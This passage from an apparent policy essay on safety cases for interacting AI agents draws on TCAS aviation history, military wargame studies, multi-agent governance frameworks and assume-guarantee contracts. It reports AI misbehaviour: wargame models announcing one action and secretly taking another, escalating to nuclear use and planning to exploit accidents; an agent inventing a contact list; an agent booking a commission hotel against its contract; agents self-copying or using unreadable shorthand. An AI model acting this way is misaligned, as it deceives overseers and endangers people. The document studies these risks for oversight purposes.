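Three Eurocontrol managers, including the programme's safety manager, met Ladkin in November 2002. He recounts in *The RVSM Pre-Implementation Safety Case* that they believed he had misunderstood both the argument and the data behind it. The halved gap did not cause the Überlingen collision, since both aircraft were at the same level. But later figures support Ladkin's view that the calculation needed to account for TCAS separately. Chabert and Drévillon estimated that one flaw in TCAS version 7.0 caused a collision risk of 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, more than four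 times ICAO's target for all vertical errors. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the estimate covers all European airspace and does not subtract the collisions that TCAS prevents.

### From first warning to mandatory repair

The flaw was in how TCAS responded when a pilot disobeyed its instructions. Version 7.0 could reverse them, so that the aircraft told to climb would descend and the other would climb. At Überlingen this would have matched what the Tupolev was already doing. But to avoid frequent reversals, version 7.0 reversed only if the aircraft that would now be told to descend was already more than 100 feet below the other. The Tupolev and the Boeing were at nearly the same altitude as they descended, so this condition was never met.

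Eurocontrol's researchers had predicted this problem more than two years before the accident. The repair took much longer:

- **Early 2000:** Simulations for Eurocontrol reveal the flaw.
- **2001:** It contributes to an accident near Yaizu, in Japan.
- **July 2002:** It contributes to the Überlingen collision.
- **2004:** Researchers propose new reversal logic, and RTCA reconvenes its TCAS committee.
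- **2008:** RTCA approves version 7.1 in June and EUROCAE in September, according to the reference article *TCAS II version 7.1*.
- **December 2011:** The European Commission makes version 7.1 compulsory.
- **1 March 2012:** The requirement takes effect for new aircraft.
- **1 December 2015:** It takes effect for existing aircraft.

Nearly 16 years passed between the first warning and the last deadline. A developer that releases twelve versions of an agent a year would have released about 190 in that time.

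Some of the delay was justified. Version 7.1 detects when an aircraft is moving against its instruction and can reverse the instruction earlier, but a reversal at the wrong moment could itself cause a collision, so several European and American organisations tested the change. They also dealt with a second flaw, which was that some pilots who heard "adjust vertical speed" climbed or descended faster when they were supposed to slow down. In 2003 one crew over France nearly doubled its rate of climb and came within 300 feet vertically of another airliner. Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "level off".

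Waiting was dangerous too. In July 2008 Chabert and Drévillon estimated that the two flaws together would cause one collision every three years in Europe, over 25 times the tolerable rate for equipment failures. The new version would reduce this to one every 12 years. They described the end of 2013 as "likely a late date" for completing the change, and the Commission's final deadline was almost two years later. If no airline had upgraded early, their estimate would imply two or three collisions between the study and the deadline.

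Chabert and Drévillon considered it typical for most airlines to wait until just before a deadline to upgrade, since each airline pays for its own upgrade but shares the benefit with every aircraft it meets. A legal deadline solved this problem. The European aviation safety agency, EASA, notes that the EU required version 7.1 earlier than ICAO did.

The same law, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011* (2011), required pilots to follow TCAS immediately even if a controller told them otherwise, unless this would endanger the aircraft. This settled the question that had divided the Tupolev's crew. In 2025 the Commission amended the regulation to allow a newer system, ACAS Xa, as an alternative to TCAS version 7.1.

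### Why this is easier for aircraft than for AI agents

Despite its delays, central ownership produced results that individual airlines could not have. Eurocontrol could calculate the risk for a whole continent's traffic, and its researchers found the reversal flaw before it had contributed to an accident. If airlines and manufacturers had each fixed the flaw separately, their systems might have become incompatible.

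This was possible in aviation partly because there was one decision logic to examine, and equipment needed official approval before anyone could fly with it. Crews also had to report TCAS manoeuvres, and ground stations could measure heights without relying on reports. AI agents need no comparable certificate to negotiate or trade, and their developers can change them overnight.

Aviation also has an advantage that no regulator could create. Two pilots on a collision course both want to avoid the collision, and neither cares much which of them climbs. Once one pilot trusts that the other will descend, climbing is the best choice. The danger is what was earlier called miscoordination, which a shared convention can fix.

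A pilot gains nothing by pretending that TCAS issued a "climb" instruction when it issued "descend", but an owner whose agent is dividing 100 dollars with another agent may gain by disputing the split. A regulator could prevent failed deals by giving one agent the right to 60 dollars and the other 40, but the second agent's owner would get 20 dollars less than the first's. That owner would have a reason to lobby against the rule or to build an agent that claims to be entitled to 60. An equal split would not end the dispute if one side thought it had contributed more.

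A common standard could also make some harms worse. The data link between two aircraft helps them coordinate, which passengers want, but a similar link between two sellers' agents could help them fix prices.

### Certifying a few behaviours

Supporters of a public owner could answer that a regulator does not need to approve whole agents. The EU regulation on TCAS covers one situation and a short list of instructions, and aviation regulators do not certify every decision a pilot might make in an emergency. For AI agents, a regulator could start with a few behaviours that matter regardless of the agents' goals, such as stopping when an authorised person says so, or never promising the same item to two buyers.

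Some of these rules could be enforced outside the model, much as TCAS works independently of the aircraft's navigation equipment. For example, a marketplace could run a certified reservation program that stops agents from promising the same item twice. Developers could then update their models every week without a new certificate, because the reservation program would stay the same. Such a program would have prevented the double promises in BazaarBench, as long as the agents made no deals elsewhere.

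Other rules depend on the model. A ban on locking other agents out of a shared computer would need new tests with each release, since training can change how an agent responds to a rival. No short list of rules would cover every harm, since an agent could obey them all and still refuse the last reasonable offer for a café's flour.

Überlingen also suggests that certifying a behaviour only works if everyone knows when it takes priority. Suppose a shared safety program tells two purchasing agents to stop, but one agent's owner has told it to finish the purchase tonight. If the standard does not specify which instruction takes priority, one developer may train its agent to obey the program and another may train its agent to obey the owner. Each choice could look reasonable in that developer's own safety case. An exchange can halt trading while people resolve such a conflict, but an aircraft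 cannot stop in mid-air, and an agent cannot stop partway through some physical tasks.

The regulator would also have to be ready to replace its own standard. Every TCAS unit built to version 7.0 had the same reversal flaw, whichever company made it. A mistake in a developer's own rules may affect only that company's agents, but a mistake in a compulsory rule affects every company's agents, and a company that notices it may not be allowed to fix it on its own.

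### Who checks the public owner

A public owner may find it hard to judge its own argument. Eurocontrol promoted RVSM, wrote the safety case and monitored the results. Everyone on the approval list of Izquierdo's report worked for Eurocontrol, including the safety manager who had defended the original safety case to Ladkin. Izquierdo still wrote openly that the evidence for two of the report's main claims was too weak. But a body that had spent years preparing a change would find it awkward to conclude that the change should not have gone ahead.

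A regulator that writes the safety case therefore needs an outside judge. Aviation's outside critics had limited power. Ladkin could publish his objection but could not require an answer. The BFU, which was independent of Eurocontrol and ICAO, examined the rules thoroughly, but only after 71 people had died, and it could only recommend changes.

One remedy is to divide the work between two public agencies. One could write the safety argument about how agents interact, and the other, with its own staff and access to the same data, could have the power to reject it. The second agency would need to look especially hard at anything the first left out because it judged that including it could only make the result safer. Both would need authority over every company involved, which is harder to arrange across borders and impossible between rival armed forces that accept no common regulator.

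## Military systems: escalation with no common regulator

No public body can do for rival armed forces what Eurocontrol did for airlines. Each side keeps its systems secret and answers only to its own government. Unlike two pilots on a collision course, each side may also gain when the other's system fails.

In an essay for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva describe how two states' AI agents could drive each other into a conflict. One agent attacks computer networks and learns that more aggressive attacks get further. The other defends them and learns that striking back works better than blocking. Both do their jobs well, but the cyberattacks escalate until they cause damage in the real world.

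### Models from three companies in a nuclear crisis

The most detailed public evidence on escalation between different companies' models comes from Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. A turn worked as follows:

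1. Each model assessed the situation and predicted the other side's next move.
2. It announced what it intended to do, then secretly chose one of 30 actions, which ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement.
3. The program revealed both actions at once. The side that had escalated further gained territory.
4. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15% chance of an accident that made it one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

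In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. The table excludes games between copies of the same model from the wins but includes them in the other rows.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 64% | 79% |
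| Reached all-out nuclear war | Never | Twice, through accidents | Once, by choice |

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, and no model ever chose one. Opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear-level action.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior most. In games without one, its most severe action was typically nuclear posturing. When the scenario set a final turn, it typically went as far as threatening an all-out nuclear attack. In one such game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 was relatively restrained for 18 turns. On turn 19, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 rarely carried out its threats, and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose a series of nuclear strikes that it called "strictly limited", and an accident escalated them into all-out nuclear war.

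The choice of opponent mattered as much as the deadline. In a crisis over an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. When GPT-5.2 met Claude in the same crisis, the game passed the threshold for nuclear use and ended after 19 turns. If OpenAI had tested its model only against itself, this scenario would have looked safe, and the truces between copies of Claude could mislead Anthropic in the same way.

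### Why real crises may differ

The rules of Payne's game favoured escalation, because the side that went further gained territory unless the game ended in mutual destruction. The prompts may also have encouraged escalation, since they described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and some told a leader that the opportunity might not come again. Payne answers that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role, but the models still had no real populations to lose.

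The sample was also small. GPT-5.2 played 12 games against other models, eight of them with deadlines, and all six of its wins came in games with deadlines. If deadlines made no difference, six wins would all fall in those eight games about 3% of the time, so the pattern is probably not chance. But the games with deadlines also involved different crises, and Payne could not fully separate the two effects.

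Earlier research had similar results. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, simulated eight countries and tested five language models. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. One model played all eight countries in each run, so the study could not show how different companies' models would interact. Payne also cites a comparison by Lamparth and colleagues that found language models more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

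Escalation may be easier to reduce than these results suggest. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple, non-technical changes substantially reduced escalation in a wargame from an earlier study. Such changes would help a state control its own model, but the state could not make an opponent adopt them.

Payne points out that nobody proposes to let language models decide on nuclear war. But armed forces already use AI for intelligence analysis and decision support, where a model's advice could make a human more likely to escalate.

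### States review only their own weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state carries out this review itself and does not have to publish the result.

Article 36 does not mention an opponent's autonomous systems. A reviewer might still have to consider them, for instance if an enemy's decoys could make a weapon fire at civilians. But the review is about legality, and escalation can be legal. For example, two drones that return fire only at military targets may both comply with the law of war while turning a brief clash into a long one.

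The United States has not joined the protocol, but it reviews the legality of its weapons under its own rules. The main rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development and again before use. The military must also look for unanticipated emergent behaviour and test that a weapon works as expected against "adaptive adversaries" who take realistic countermeasures. If the expected countermeasures change substantially, the weapon needs a new review.

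These requirements are stricter than any that apply to commercial agents, and a tester could reasonably treat an enemy's AI system as an adaptive adversary. However, the 2023 directive does not mention escalation. Its goal is to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or objects that commanders did not intend as targets. Two drones could start a war even if each attacked only the targets its commanders intended.

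The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, so it would not cover the two agents in the SIPRI essay. It also exempts certain human-supervised defensive systems from review by senior officials, including those that protect unmanned vessels by firing at equipment such as incoming drones. The military still has to test these systems, but two navies' automatic defences are among the systems most likely to meet without warning.

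A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on friendly forces or civilians. The United States could lose its access to foreign bases after such an incident, so an adversary might manipulate a hastily introduced weapon to cause one, and a safety case that covers only accidents would not address that manipulation.

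### The Geneva decision

States have discussed common rules for autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. At the parties' conference in November 2026, 98 states backed a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

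A UN arms conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. It instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's report. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from both the United States and Russia. Experts have two years to draw up the text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

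Even a binding agreement might not cover escalation between two sides' systems, because the talks have mostly been about human control over the use of force and the protection of civilians. A rule that a person must be able to stop each weapon would help, but people on both sides might see only part of the exchange and have only seconds to react.

### Agreements that do not require sharing secrets

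Rivals have managed dangerous encounters without showing each other their weapons. In 1972, after several collisions between their warships, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It requires ships to keep clear of the other side's formations, to signal their manoeuvres, and not to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at passing ships. The two navies agreed to meet every year to review it. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems.

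Rules of conduct make an opponent's behaviour easier to interpret. Suppose one in 1,000 encounters between two navies' unmanned patrol boats is a real attack, and an attacker always aims its weapons first. If boats also aim their weapons in 10% of harmless encounters, only about 1% of the encounters in which a boat aims its weapons are attacks. If an agreement cuts harmless aiming to 0.1%, about half are. That is still too uncertain for a boat to open fire, but it is a good reason to alert a human. A navy's safety case could include the other side's compliance with the agreement as an operating assumption.

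Hotlines help states explain their actions after the fact. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow why American aircraft were heading towards the area. Models in Payne's game had no such channel, although 86% of the games included an accident that the other side could not tell from a deliberate attack. With a hotline, a state's safety case could assume that someone with authority will answer within, say, ten minutes, and regular test calls would show whether that is true.

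However, the caller may lie. In Payne's game, the models' actions matched their announcements only about 70% of the time, and some models planned to exploit their own accidents. An apology is more convincing if the caller also takes a visible step, such as withdrawing its boats. A hotline is also useless if the other side's systems strike back within two seconds.

For that reason, states may also need limits on automatic response. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Limits for other weapons could set a minimum delay before a system strikes back or cap the force it uses.

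Suppose side B's system attacks side A by mistake with one unit of force. A's system answers each attack with *a* times the force it received, and B's answers with *b* times. The exchange dies out only if *a* × *b* is less than 1. Otherwise it continues until someone intervenes or one side runs out of weapons. If both factors are 1.5, the tenth response is 58 times as strong as the first attack.

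| A's factor | B's factor | Total force that hits A | Total force that hits B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.3 | 4.7 |

A can end the exchange on its own by limiting its factor to 0.6, but it then suffers more than B, which made the mistake. Both do better if each accepts a limit of 0.9. In its safety case, A would then guarantee that its own system stays within 0.9 and assume that B's does too, which is an assume-guarantee argument between enemies. That assumption has to be reliable, because if B's real factor were 1.1, the exchange would still die out, but the total force hitting A would rise from 5.3 to 100.

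### When an opponent exploits restraint

A state that publishes a limit tells its opponent what it can get away with. Payne's games support this worry. GPT-5.2 had a reputation for keeping its word, and in games without deadlines it reliably promised restraint and showed it. Its opponents escalated because they did not expect it to respond. In an earlier study by Payne and Alloui-Cros, OpenAI's models cooperated so readily in a repeated game that hostile opponents ruined them.

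Whether an agreement can survive this depends on what a side would gain from a surprise attack. In the earlier example of two nations' cyber-defence agents, waiting for human approval is worth 6 if the other side waits and 2 if it acts, while acting is worth 4 and 3. If *p* is the chance that the other side waits, the expected value is 2 + 4*p* for waiting and 3 + *p* for acting, so waiting is better when *p* is above one third. An agreement that raised each side's confidence that the other will wait from 20% to 50% would be enough to switch both agents from acting to waiting, even though neither fully trusts the other.

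If acting against an opponent who waits were worth 7 instead of 4, acting would be worth 3 + 4*p*, one more than waiting, however likely the other side is to wait. No promise would help, because the more each side believed it, the more an attack would be worth. The states would first have to make a surprise attack less rewarding, for instance by spreading out their forces so that enough survive to retaliate.

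A limit is harder to exploit if it restricts only the automatic response. A navy can promise that its unmanned boats will wait ten minutes before returning fire and still reserve the right to sink the attacker afterwards. The navy risks losing a boat, which it can replace. The same promise would be reckless for a system that protects a crewed ship from incoming missiles, because the crew might die before the ten minutes were up. States will therefore find it easier to limit attacks on the enemy's boats and bases than the interception of missiles already in flight.

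### Checking that the other side complies

The 1972 agreement did not need inspectors, because a captain could see whether the other ship was aiming its guns. But with software, a state could show inspectors a cautious version of its system and install another one the next day, and no state would let a rival study its code closely enough to prevent this.

States can get around part of the problem by agreeing on rules about behaviour that the other side can observe. A rule that a human must approve every shot is almost impossible to check from outside, because an officer who presses a button without thinking looks the same as a careful one. But a shot fired after ten seconds would clearly break a rule of "no return fire within ten minutes", whether a person or a machine decided to fire.

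But a clean record in peacetime is weak evidence of how a system will behave in a crisis. If an opponent's boats kept to the rules in 300 independent encounters, a navy could be 95% confident that they break them in less than about 1% of similar encounters. That estimate would not apply to a crisis, because the conditions would be different. Opponents who had correctly seen GPT-5.2 as restrained for many turns failed to predict what it would do when it was about to lose. A state could also keep a second version of its software for wartime, which no number of peaceful encounters would reveal.

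A navy's safety case could therefore rely on rules of conduct during ordinary patrols, when the navy can see a violation and usually survive it. For a crisis, the navy would need a separate argument. It would have to assume that the other side has stopped complying, and show that its own boats would neither start a war by mistake nor be destroyed while waiting for orders.

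## Shared responsibility: the Australian and Singaporean frameworks of 2026

Companies whose agents trade with one another can cooperate more easily than rival navies because they can sign contracts, use the same marketplace and take disputes to court. Two frameworks from 2026, one for the Australian government and one from an international scientific meeting in Singapore, divide the work of keeping such agents safe among everyone involved, according to what each party is best placed to do. These separate duties are difficult to turn into one argument that the agents will be safe together.

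### Three tiers of common governance

The Australian framework comes from Gradient Institute, a research organisation that the government paid to study agents working across company boundaries. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, sort systems into three tiers by how much governance any two interacting agents are certain to share.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Basis for trust | Example |
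|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation, which governs every agent | It knows where each agent came from | A company's internal help desk |
| Federated governance | Several organisations by agreement, or a go-between such as a marketplace | The rules bind everyone | Buyers' and suppliers' agents in one marketplace |
| Open environment | Nobody | Only what an agent can verify for itself | A shopping agent that deals with unknown sellers online |

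The tier depends on who governs the agents, not on who built them. A company that runs agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on its own servers is still under singular governance. It can leave that tier without noticing, for instance if it builds a customer-service agent for people and customers start sending their own agents. Separate channels for people and agents would not solve this, because an agent can use the channel for people without identifying itself as an agent.

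Much of the framework covers systems that companies have not yet built. When Reid and colleagues consulted businesses in 2026, they found that few connected their agents to one another on purpose. For example, Pactum's agents already negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, but the suppliers still use human negotiators.

### Who can act when something goes wrong

A failure in the AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, shows how much one organisation can do when it governs every agent. In mid-2025, four agents from different companies were organising an event. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file named after the list, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

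Sage could act alone because it controlled the shared files and the agents' access to them. It could have labelled each file with its author and source, or restored an earlier version. It eventually banned o3. Using models from several companies had not prevented the mistake from spreading.

Under federated governance, more parties have to act. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000 on servers in an online marketplace. While the agent negotiates over several days, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to pay more than $10,000.

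The buyer could have made its agent recheck its internal limit before committing, but the seller cannot see that limit. The marketplace could have added a cooling-off period, and it can settle the dispute. Once the seller has started to act on the deal, the buyer cannot cancel it alone.

In an open environment, the party that suffers may have almost no power to act. One agent could register under many identities that give one another good reviews (a Sybil attack), and another company's agent could then trust what looks like a popular seller. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, or 88 agents per person.

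An identity register that tied each agent to a verified owner would expose the fake reviews, but nobody has the authority to make every agent join one. The company that trusted the seller can only limit how much it risks on sellers it doesn't know.

### Risks that nobody owns

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary of the study, describes how the study maps who can act on each risk and which risks nobody can currently act on. Some of these gaps would close if companies set up a shared framework, because a marketplace could then require joint tests and monitor for patterns across all the companies' agents.

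Without a shared framework, a company can test its agent against stand-ins it builds itself, such as copies of the same agent. Reid and colleagues consider this a weaker test, and Payne's war games showed why. GPT-5.2 escalated further against Claude than against a copy of itself in the same crisis.

Other tasks have no existing owner at all.

| Task | Why nobody does it |
|---|---|
| Making different vendors' identity systems work together | No institution has clear responsibility for it |
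| Issuing and revoking identities for agents on the open internet | No issuer has the authority, the funding and wide enough trust |
| Running a reputation system that resists fake identities | Many platforms would have to agree on it |
| Stopping a failure that spreads across platforms | The operators have no forum for a joint halt and may lack legal cover |
| Noticing when a group of agents gains too much influence | No platform sits between all the agents |
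| Shutting down agents that copy themselves without permission | Nobody can enforce a shutdown everywhere |
| Keeping agents' messages readable to people | Nobody has to prevent agents from developing their own shorthand |
| Sharing information about minor failures | Companies find them internally and worry about their reputations |
| Answering for harm that many reasonable actions cause together | No single action was decisive, so victims have nobody to pursue |

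Reid and colleagues also mention a danger outside the scope of their study. Companies may hand one decision after another to agents, each time for good reasons, until people have little control over the systems they live with, and no single failure would reveal that this had happened.

### Duties for developers and deployers

The Singapore framework grew out of a meeting in May 2026 that brought together researchers, AI companies and government bodies. One of its ten principles for managing agents, multi-agent stability, covers failures that arise from how agents interact. It divides the duties by role:

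- **Agent developers** set rules for how agents delegate work and share information. They also analyse how errors could spread, build up or affect many agents at once.
- **Deployers** set up the agents within the developers' limits and test how they behave together, even if each agent has passed its own tests.
- **Developers and deployers together** design safeguards for the whole system and run tests across deployments that share models, tools or infrastructure.

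This principle gives no separate duty to the company that trained the underlying model. This omission is notable because the choice of model largely determined whether agents in Anthropic's codebase experiment fought or made peace.

The two frameworks lead to different answers in the following case. Two food manufacturers use purchasing agents from different developers. Their regular supplier has only 100 tonnes of cocoa left, at a fixed price. It holds the cocoa until six o'clock so they can agree on a split. Each agent asks for 60 tonnes and neither gives way. The offer expires, the supplier sells to someone else, and both factories stop.

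| | Australian tiers | Singapore duties |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to act depends on | Whether the companies share a framework | Whether a party builds or uses the agents |
| Before the talks | A marketplace can require joint tests. Without one, each company tests against stand-ins | Developers set rules for the agents, companies test how they interact, and all of them test shared parts together |
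| When the talks stall | A marketplace can ration the cocoa. Without one, neither company can bind the other | Joint safeguards take effect, if the parties have designed any |

The Australian tiers are more useful if a marketplace hosts the agents' negotiations, because they show which measures its operator can add. Reid and colleagues suggest quotas or rationing for shared resources, ways for agents to make binding promises, and a process for settling disputes. If the agents negotiate by email with no common rules, most of these tools are unavailable.

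The Singapore duties apply in both settings, since every agent has a developer and a deployer. But the joint duties depend on the parties knowing about one another, and the two developers might not learn of each other until after the factories have stopped. Under another of the ten principles, whoever runs the software that coordinates agents from several organisations should oversee the whole chain, but two buyers who bargain as equals have no such coordinator.

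Both frameworks help establish who could do each part of the work, but neither names a party that must argue, before the talks begin, that the parts together are enough.

### How engineers combine separate safety arguments

Engineers have a method for combining safety arguments from different suppliers. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024), in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, explain how to divide a safety case into modules. Both work for DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial systems. Their method gives each component a contract, written (*A*, *G*), where *A* is a set of assumptions and *G* is a guarantee. The component must deliver *G* whenever everything in *A* is true. The argument then has three steps:

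1. The maker of each component writes a module showing that the guarantee holds if the assumptions do.
2. For each assumption, someone writes a joining module. It shows that another component's guarantee, or a condition the whole system already relies on, is strong enough to make the assumption true.
3. Once the joining modules cover every assumption, the guarantee for the whole system follows.

Suppose a ship's steering computer works safely if it has the ship's position to within five metres, and the navigation receiver is guaranteed accurate to within three. The joining module shows that three metres is good enough and that both figures apply in the same weather. If a new receiver is guaranteed accurate only to within four metres, engineers have to write a new module for the receiver and check the join again, but the steering computer's module stays the same.

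*A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025) also gives each guarantee its own module, so that reviewers can directly judge how strong the evidence for that guarantee is.

The method could greatly reduce the amount of testing AI agents need. In the earlier example, 20 developers who each released twelve versions a year needed at least 4,560 joint tests. If they all used the same contract, they would need 240 modules, one for each release, plus a check that the contract's guarantee satisfies its own assumption.

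The saving depends on the contracts covering every interaction that matters. The steering computer and the receiver could both meet their contracts while one of them jams the ship's radio. McGeorge and Glomsrud leave it to specialists to check that the contracts are complete, but nobody yet knows all the ways AI agents might affect one another.

### A promise to meet at 50

The cocoa dispute has the same structure as the division of 100 dollars, so the same assume-guarantee argument can cover both. Suppose each company guarantees that its agent will lower its demand to 50 after three failed rounds, provided the other agent does too.

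Read literally, this promise has a hole. If each agent waits for the other to go first, both can stay at 60 until the offer expires without breaking their word. The companies can fix this by making the promise depend only on what has already happened: "In round four, my agent will demand 50 unless yours has already broken this agreement." The argument now closes:

1. Company A's module shows through tests that its agent demands 50 in round four if nobody has broken the agreement.
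2. Company B's module shows the same for its agent.
3. The joining modules show that each company's guarantee matches the other's assumption. Both agents count rounds in the same way, for example, and mean the same thing by a tonne.
4. Nobody can break the agreement before round four, because it requires nothing until then. Both agents therefore demand 50, and the demands add up to 100.

Company A needs to know only what company B's agent will do in round four, without seeing company B's model or knowing whether the agent will open at 60 or 90.

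The argument fails if one side can gain by breaking the promise. Suppose B's agent still demands 60 tonnes in round four, and there is time for one more round. A's agent can accept 40 or get nothing. If it accepts, B gains 10 tonnes by cheating, but if it refuses, B loses the 50 tonnes it would have had.

If *q* is the chance that A's agent gives in, B expects 60 × *q* tonnes from cheating and 50 from keeping its promise, so B gains by cheating when *q* is above five sixths, or about 83%. A company that guarantees its agent will always avoid a deadlock therefore gives others a reason to exploit it. Each company could instead put down a deposit worth more than 10 tonnes of cocoa, which it would lose if it cheated. Neither would then gain by cheating, but someone would have to hold the deposits and decide who had broken the agreement.

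A change of model can also break the argument. Suppose B's developer releases a new version that lowers its demand only to 55, so the demands add up to 105 and the deal fails. A's agent still behaves as promised and A's tests are still accurate, but A's assumption about B is now false. B's developer has to correct its agent or its module, and someone has to check the join again. But first A has to learn that B's agent has changed, and B may not know either if the developer updated the model without notice.

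### Enforcing the promise and naming who answers for it

Software might be able to enforce such a promise whatever model an agent uses. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes running an agent inside a program that controls all its contact with the outside world. Before each action, the agent must give the program a mathematical proof that the action respects the contract. The program blocks the action if the proof fails.

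In one example, a family hires a travel agency's agent and allows only hotels rated at least seven out of ten. The agent tries to book a lower-rated hotel that pays the agency a commission. The program blocks the booking without any information about the agent's motive. It could block a demand for 55 tonnes in the same way.

So far, Ciliberto and colleagues have worked out the method only for one agent under one contract. Blocking an agent's demand for 55 tonnes also doesn't make it demand 50, so the manufacturers would need a default split in case an agent did nothing. The contract could also be wrong, since a guaranteed 50 tonnes is of little use to a factory that needs at least 55 to run its production line.

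Their method for recording responsibility may be useful even without the software. For every condition that the safety argument relies on, the parties record how they deal with it: a proof, a named party who maintains the condition and answers for failures, a measure that reduces the risk, or a decision to accept the risk. For the cocoa agreement, the record might look like this:

| Condition or risk | How the parties deal with it | Who answers for it |
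|---|---|---|
| Each agent demands 50 in round four | Proof, or tests that reduce the risk | The agent's developer |
| Both agents count rounds in the same way | Named party | Whoever hosts the talks |
| Each company reports a change of model | Named party | Each company for its own agent |
| One side might gain by cheating | Deposits that reduce the risk | Whoever holds the deposits |
| 50 tonnes might be too little | Accepted risk | Both companies |

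Someone also has to check that this list is complete and that the parts still fit together after each change, which may not happen if everyone shares responsibility for it.

### A safety duty that every agent shares

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found this problem in teams of AI agents. They asked Claude agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

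The agents could not achieve both safety and savings. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, and 28 of the 100 patients in the final test had sepsis. Catching 95% of the cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445.

The researchers compared a single agent with a team in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the single agent's program caught 59 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than the team's did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

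Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it endangered patients or try to fix it. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Each programmer mostly kept to its own part, which is often what a developer wants from an agent, but nobody took charge of the whole program.

The table shows how much higher the percentage of sepsis cases caught was under each arrangement than with the ordinary team, in percentage points, after accounting for differences between the models.

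| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 points |
| Team with a safety lead who could change any file | 26 points |
| Team with both | 32 points |

Telling every programming agent that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety and having the agents review one another's work both failed to close the gap. The safety lead worked mainly by getting the team to test the program and fix the problems they found. The written specification seems to have worked by making each agent more cautious in its own part.

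The evidence from a second task was weaker. Agents built a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, and teams scored 3 to 17 points below a single agent on safety. Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap in the sepsis task, had the smallest here. Opus 4.7 was the only model for which differences in testing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap. Combining a safety lead with a written specification was still the most reliable remedy, although it closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6.

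The agents in each team that Srinivasan and colleagues studied worked towards a shared goal and ran on the same Claude model. Separate companies would probably find it harder to share a duty. The safety lead in the study could change any file, but nobody at one cocoa buyer can change the other buyer's agent. To save money, companies may also neglect a joint duty, as the three firms did in the earlier liability example. A safety lead for several companies would need contractual powers and a reason to use them.

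### One integrator for the joint argument

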